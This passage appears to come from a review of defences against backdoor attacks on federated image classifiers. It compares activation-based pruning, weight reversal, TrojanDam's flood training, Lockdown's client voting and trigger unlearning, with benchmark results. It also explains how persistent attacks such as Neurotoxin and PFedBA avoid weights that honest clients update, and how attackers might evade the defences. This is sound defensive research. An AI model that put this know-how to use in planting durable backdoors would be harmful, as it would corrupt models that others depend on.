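The difference in layer could matter a great deal. Each input to the first fully connected layer is normally one filter's output at one position, so the baseline can disable a filter in one corner of the image and leave it working elsewhere, whereas Wu and colleagues remove the whole filter.

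That may be why the baseline did so well on MNIST, where Wu and colleagues' pruning left most backdoors intact. Images of handwritten digits have blank margins. If the trigger lies in the margin, the positions that respond to it are mostly inactive on clean images, even when the same filter is active in the middle of the image. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame, so positions in the corners are active on clean images too. This would explain the sharp difference between the results on handwriting and photographs, but Ding and colleagues did not test it.

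### Why reversal can work where deletion fails

Pruning a set $Q$ of rarely active inputs subtracts $\sum_{i \in Q} x_i (w_i^0 + \Delta w_i)$ from the layer's output, while reversal subtracts $2\sum_{i \in Q} x_i\, \Delta w_i$. If the initial weights are small compared with the changes, reversal subtracts about twice as much.

Suppose the trigger adds 10 to the score of the attacker's class, 4 of it through quiet inputs and 6 through busy ones, and that the attack needs at least 5 to succeed. Pruning the quiet inputs leaves 6, and the attack still works. Reversing them leaves 6 − 4 = 2, and it fails. (This treats the layer's outputs as class scores, which is a simplification because further layers follow.)

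So reversal can succeed even if the ranking found only part of the backdoor. In the example, most of the backdoor depends on busy inputs that neither method changes, and reversal works better than deletion because it makes the quiet inputs counteract the backdoor. The results suggest that the quiet inputs carry part of the backdoor and that deletion leaves some of the information in the ranking unused.

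The Fashion-MNIST result, in which the model mistook 0.6% of triggered T-shirts for shirts, fits this account. Classifiers easily confuse the two, so a model that only ignored the trigger would probably have a higher error rate. The low rate suggests that the trigger had become evidence against shirts, the attacker's class.

Two further experiments would make the comparison more conclusive, but Ding and colleagues report neither. Resetting the quiet inputs' weights to their initial values would remove what training had added without reversing it, and reversing randomly chosen inputs would show how much the ranking contributes. They also did not test an attacker who deliberately uses inputs that are active on clean images, in which case reversal would affect less of the backdoor.

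Reversal lowered clean accuracy more when the poisoning was weaker. With 30% of clients malicious and a distributed trigger on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy dropped by about one point when attackers had poisoned 60% of their data, and five points when they had poisoned 20%. Attack success afterwards was 1.0% and 3.1%, respectively.

Client rankings could in principle replace the server's images. Clients would rank the inputs to the fully connected layer, and the server would reverse those inputs in order of mean rank. Ding and colleagues leave a version without auxiliary data to future work.

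### Rarely active and rarely updated

Other defences start from the rarely changed weights that Shi and colleagues called "redundant neurons". These weights only partly overlap with those of dormant filters, because a weight's gradient depends on more than how often its filter activates.

Take one weight $v$ in a filter followed by ReLU. On a single image, the gradient that determines how training changes $v$ is

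$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_p e_p \cdot \mathbf{1}[z_p > 0] \cdot y_p$$

The sum runs over the positions $p$ in the filter's grid. At each position, $z_p$ is the filter's output, $y_p$ is the value that $v$ multiplies, and $e_p$ measures how much a change in the output would change the network's error. The middle factor is 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere.

When a filter is completely dormant on clean images, every term in its gradient is zero, so its weights are rarely updated. The weights that later layers apply to its output also stay unchanged, because their gradients are proportional to that output.

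A frequently active filter can still contain weights that hardly change. The gradient for $v$ is close to zero when the network already classifies its images confidently, since $e_p$ is then small, or when $v$ multiplies mostly zeros. Gradients from different clients can also cancel when they are averaged.

Attackers have to estimate which weights other clients leave unchanged. In the federated benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the success of Neurotoxin depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. They attribute this to attackers with different data selecting different weights. Together, the selected weights include more of those that honest clients use, so honest training erases the backdoor sooner.

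### Keeping rarely updated weights occupied

Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanDam*, argue that federated backdoors persist because honest updates rarely touch the weights that carry them. They tested this by comparing an ordinary backdoor with Neurotoxin, which avoids the weights that honest data changes most. One attacker took part in every round from round 800. By round 880, a version of Neurotoxin that avoided the top 10% of these weights had reached 66.4% attack success, more than twice the ordinary backdoor's rate.

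This supports the claim that conflict with honest updates hinders a backdoor. It is weaker evidence about where backdoors end up, because an attacker who avoids the busiest 10% of weights can still use the other 90%. The experiment also doesn't measure dormancy, since Dai and colleagues measured gradients. They use "activating" redundant neurons to mean giving those weights larger gradients, not making filters respond more strongly to clean images.

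Their defence fills the spare capacity that pruning would remove. At the start of each round, before sending out the global model, the server takes these steps:

1. It collects images unrelated to the clients' task, adds random noise and gives them random labels. It draws new noise and labels every round, so the model always has something new to learn. This is the flood dataset.
2. It labels a second set of unrelated images with the current model's own predictions, as a stand-in for the clients' data. This is the shadow dataset.
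3. It compares the gradients from both sets together with those from the shadow set alone. The convolution kernels with the largest average difference are the ones it considers easiest to backdoor and least important to the ordinary task. It selects kernels until they contain 15% of the model's parameters, leaving out the final classifier.
4. It trains only those kernels on both sets, with a penalty for moving far from the current model.

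Writing $G^t$ for the current global model, $w'$ for the model in training and $\lambda$ now for the strength of the penalty, the server minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert w' - G^t \rVert_2$$

The clients then train as usual, and the server limits the size of their updates before averaging them. An attacker's changes to the selected kernels now compete with what the model has learned from the flood images. The server needs no clean images from the clients' task.

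In the main tests, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, one of them malicious, and the model was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The attacks lasted 600 rounds, except for the optimised-trigger attack, which lasted 100.

| Trigger and training method | Attack success, size limit only | Attack success, flood training | Clean accuracy, size limit only | Clean accuracy, flood training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
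| Blended picture, Neurotoxin | 79.5% | 10.0% | 91.0% | 87.9% |
| Cars against a striped wall, Neurotoxin | 64.4% | 14.9% | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| Blended picture, Chameleon | 78.9% | 22.6% | 90.1% | 89.3% |
| Optimised trigger, PFedBA | 97.5% | 36.0% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

Chameleon is another attack designed to last, and PFedBA adjusts the trigger as the model changes. None of the eight other defences in the comparison held PFedBA below 82%.

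Clean accuracy fell by between half a point and three points in these tests, with larger losses for larger flood datasets. The choice of flood images mattered more. Against the blended trigger with Chameleon, attack success was about 23% when the server used photographs from CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 other classes. It rose to 65% with handwritten characters and 56% with pure noise. A server therefore needs public images with enough visual detail, which may be harder to find for some tasks.

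None of those eight defences prunes by activation, so the results do not show whether filling spare capacity works better than removing it.

### Weights that few clients choose

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the pruning method from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, which scores channels by how much they can amplify a change in their input. The test used two ResNet-9 models with the same kind of patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, one trained on pooled data and the other by federated averaging.

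Pruning worked much less well on the federated model. Attack success fell to about 30% only when pruning was so heavy that clean accuracy dropped by about 35%. In the last convolutional layer, the channels' amplification scores and overall weight sizes spanned a narrower range than in the centrally trained model, so the malicious channels did not stand out. Huang and colleagues call this "poison-coupling".

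They measured weights, not activations, so a filter that looked ordinary in their measurements could still have been dormant. Their result gives clearer reason to doubt methods that look for unusually large weights in federated models. It is still only indirect evidence against Wu and colleagues' extreme-weight removal, because a filter of ordinary overall size can contain a few extreme weights.

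The remedy in *Lockdown* resembles the majority vote, but clients choose individual weights throughout training. Each client trains only a subset of the model. After local training, it drops the smallest weights from its subset. At the start of the next round, it adds the same number of weights from outside, choosing those with the largest gradients on its own data. When training ends, the server counts how many clients' subsets include each weight, and sets the weight to zero if the count is below a threshold $\theta$. With $m_{i,j}$ equal to 1 if client $i$ includes weight $j$ and 0 otherwise, the server keeps weight $j$ only if

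$$\sum_i m_{i,j} \ge \theta$$

If no honest client includes a weight, the rule keeps it only if at least $\theta$ malicious clients do. Like rank averaging, it cannot distinguish a weight used by a backdoor from one used for a class that only a few clients have in their data.

Huang and colleagues report that, with uneven data, the method lowered attack success by 83% and clean accuracy by 2.7%. Krum lowered attack success by 86.1%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 43.6%. These results show that client votes can help remove a backdoor. But the method also restricts what each client trains, which limits where an attacker can put the backdoor, so a vote on activations after ordinary training might not work as well.

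### Erasing the response without removing neurons

*FAROS* (2026) criticises pruning for assuming that the backdoor and the main task use different neurons, and warns that pruning often damages the main task. Wehbi and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to a defence in which clients vote on the neurons that matter most for the main task. They argue that suppressing too many neurons removes useful ones, and that an attacker can spread the backdoor over many neurons to evade the defence.

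The objection fits most of the failures that Wu and colleagues report, but it is too general. In the handwriting tests of Ding and colleagues, pruning removed the backdoors and reduced accuracy by half a percentage point or less when the data was evenly distributed.

Wehbi and colleagues leave the network intact and train it to stop responding to the trigger. During training, each client looks for suspicious images in its own data and trains a small generator network to produce similar ones. The server averages the generators. Once the main model is finished, the server uses the combined generator to make images that approximate the trigger, and trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all classes for these images.

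They report attack success as low as 3.88% and clean accuracy above 91% in experiments on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, where up to 40% of clients were malicious. However, they assume that malicious clients train their generators as instructed, whereas Wu and colleagues considered clients who lie during the defence. An attacker who sent a useless generator would deprive the server of the best examples of the trigger.

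### What the benchmarks include

The two large evaluations from 2025 do not include activation-based pruning, so neither compares these methods under the same conditions. Dao and colleagues implemented 17 defences in BackFed, only one of which acts on the model after aggregation. They mention Fine-Pruning only as an option for a server with clean data, and their benchmark assumes the server has none. Pruning based on client rankings would not require the server to have that data, but BackFed has no results for it.

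Abad and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning was the third most common comparison defence in other papers. They left it out of their own experiments, where they favoured recent defences with working public code. The closest test of Wu and colleagues' method by other researchers is therefore still Fang and Chen's, which changed the point at which clients rank the filters.

Both evaluations give reasons not to extend results from small images to harder tasks. In BackFed's tests of a fixed-trigger attack on CIFAR-10, a version of Krum adapted to detect malicious updates caught 83% of them, and DeepSight caught 10%. On FEMNIST, the benchmark's handwriting dataset, the adapted Krum caught 26% and DeepSight caught 94%. With no defence, the distributed attack had a 38% success rate on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% on FEMNIST, so any defence would have looked successful against it on FEMNIST.

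Abad and colleagues tested defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. NAD, a repair method that fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it as a teacher, kept accuracy high on MNIST and left attack success between about 10% and 18%, but it severely damaged clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Metasift, which screens the training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, yet it left clean accuracy at around 12% on the easier CIFAR-100.

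Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues tested a dataset harder than CIFAR-10, where the pruning baseline was already unreliable. Both groups report only one figure for each target class. When Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on CIFAR-100 with the same attack and network, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. The pruning baseline's gap in attack success between frogs (14.5%) and dogs (84.1%) could therefore be due to the target class or only to the particular training run.
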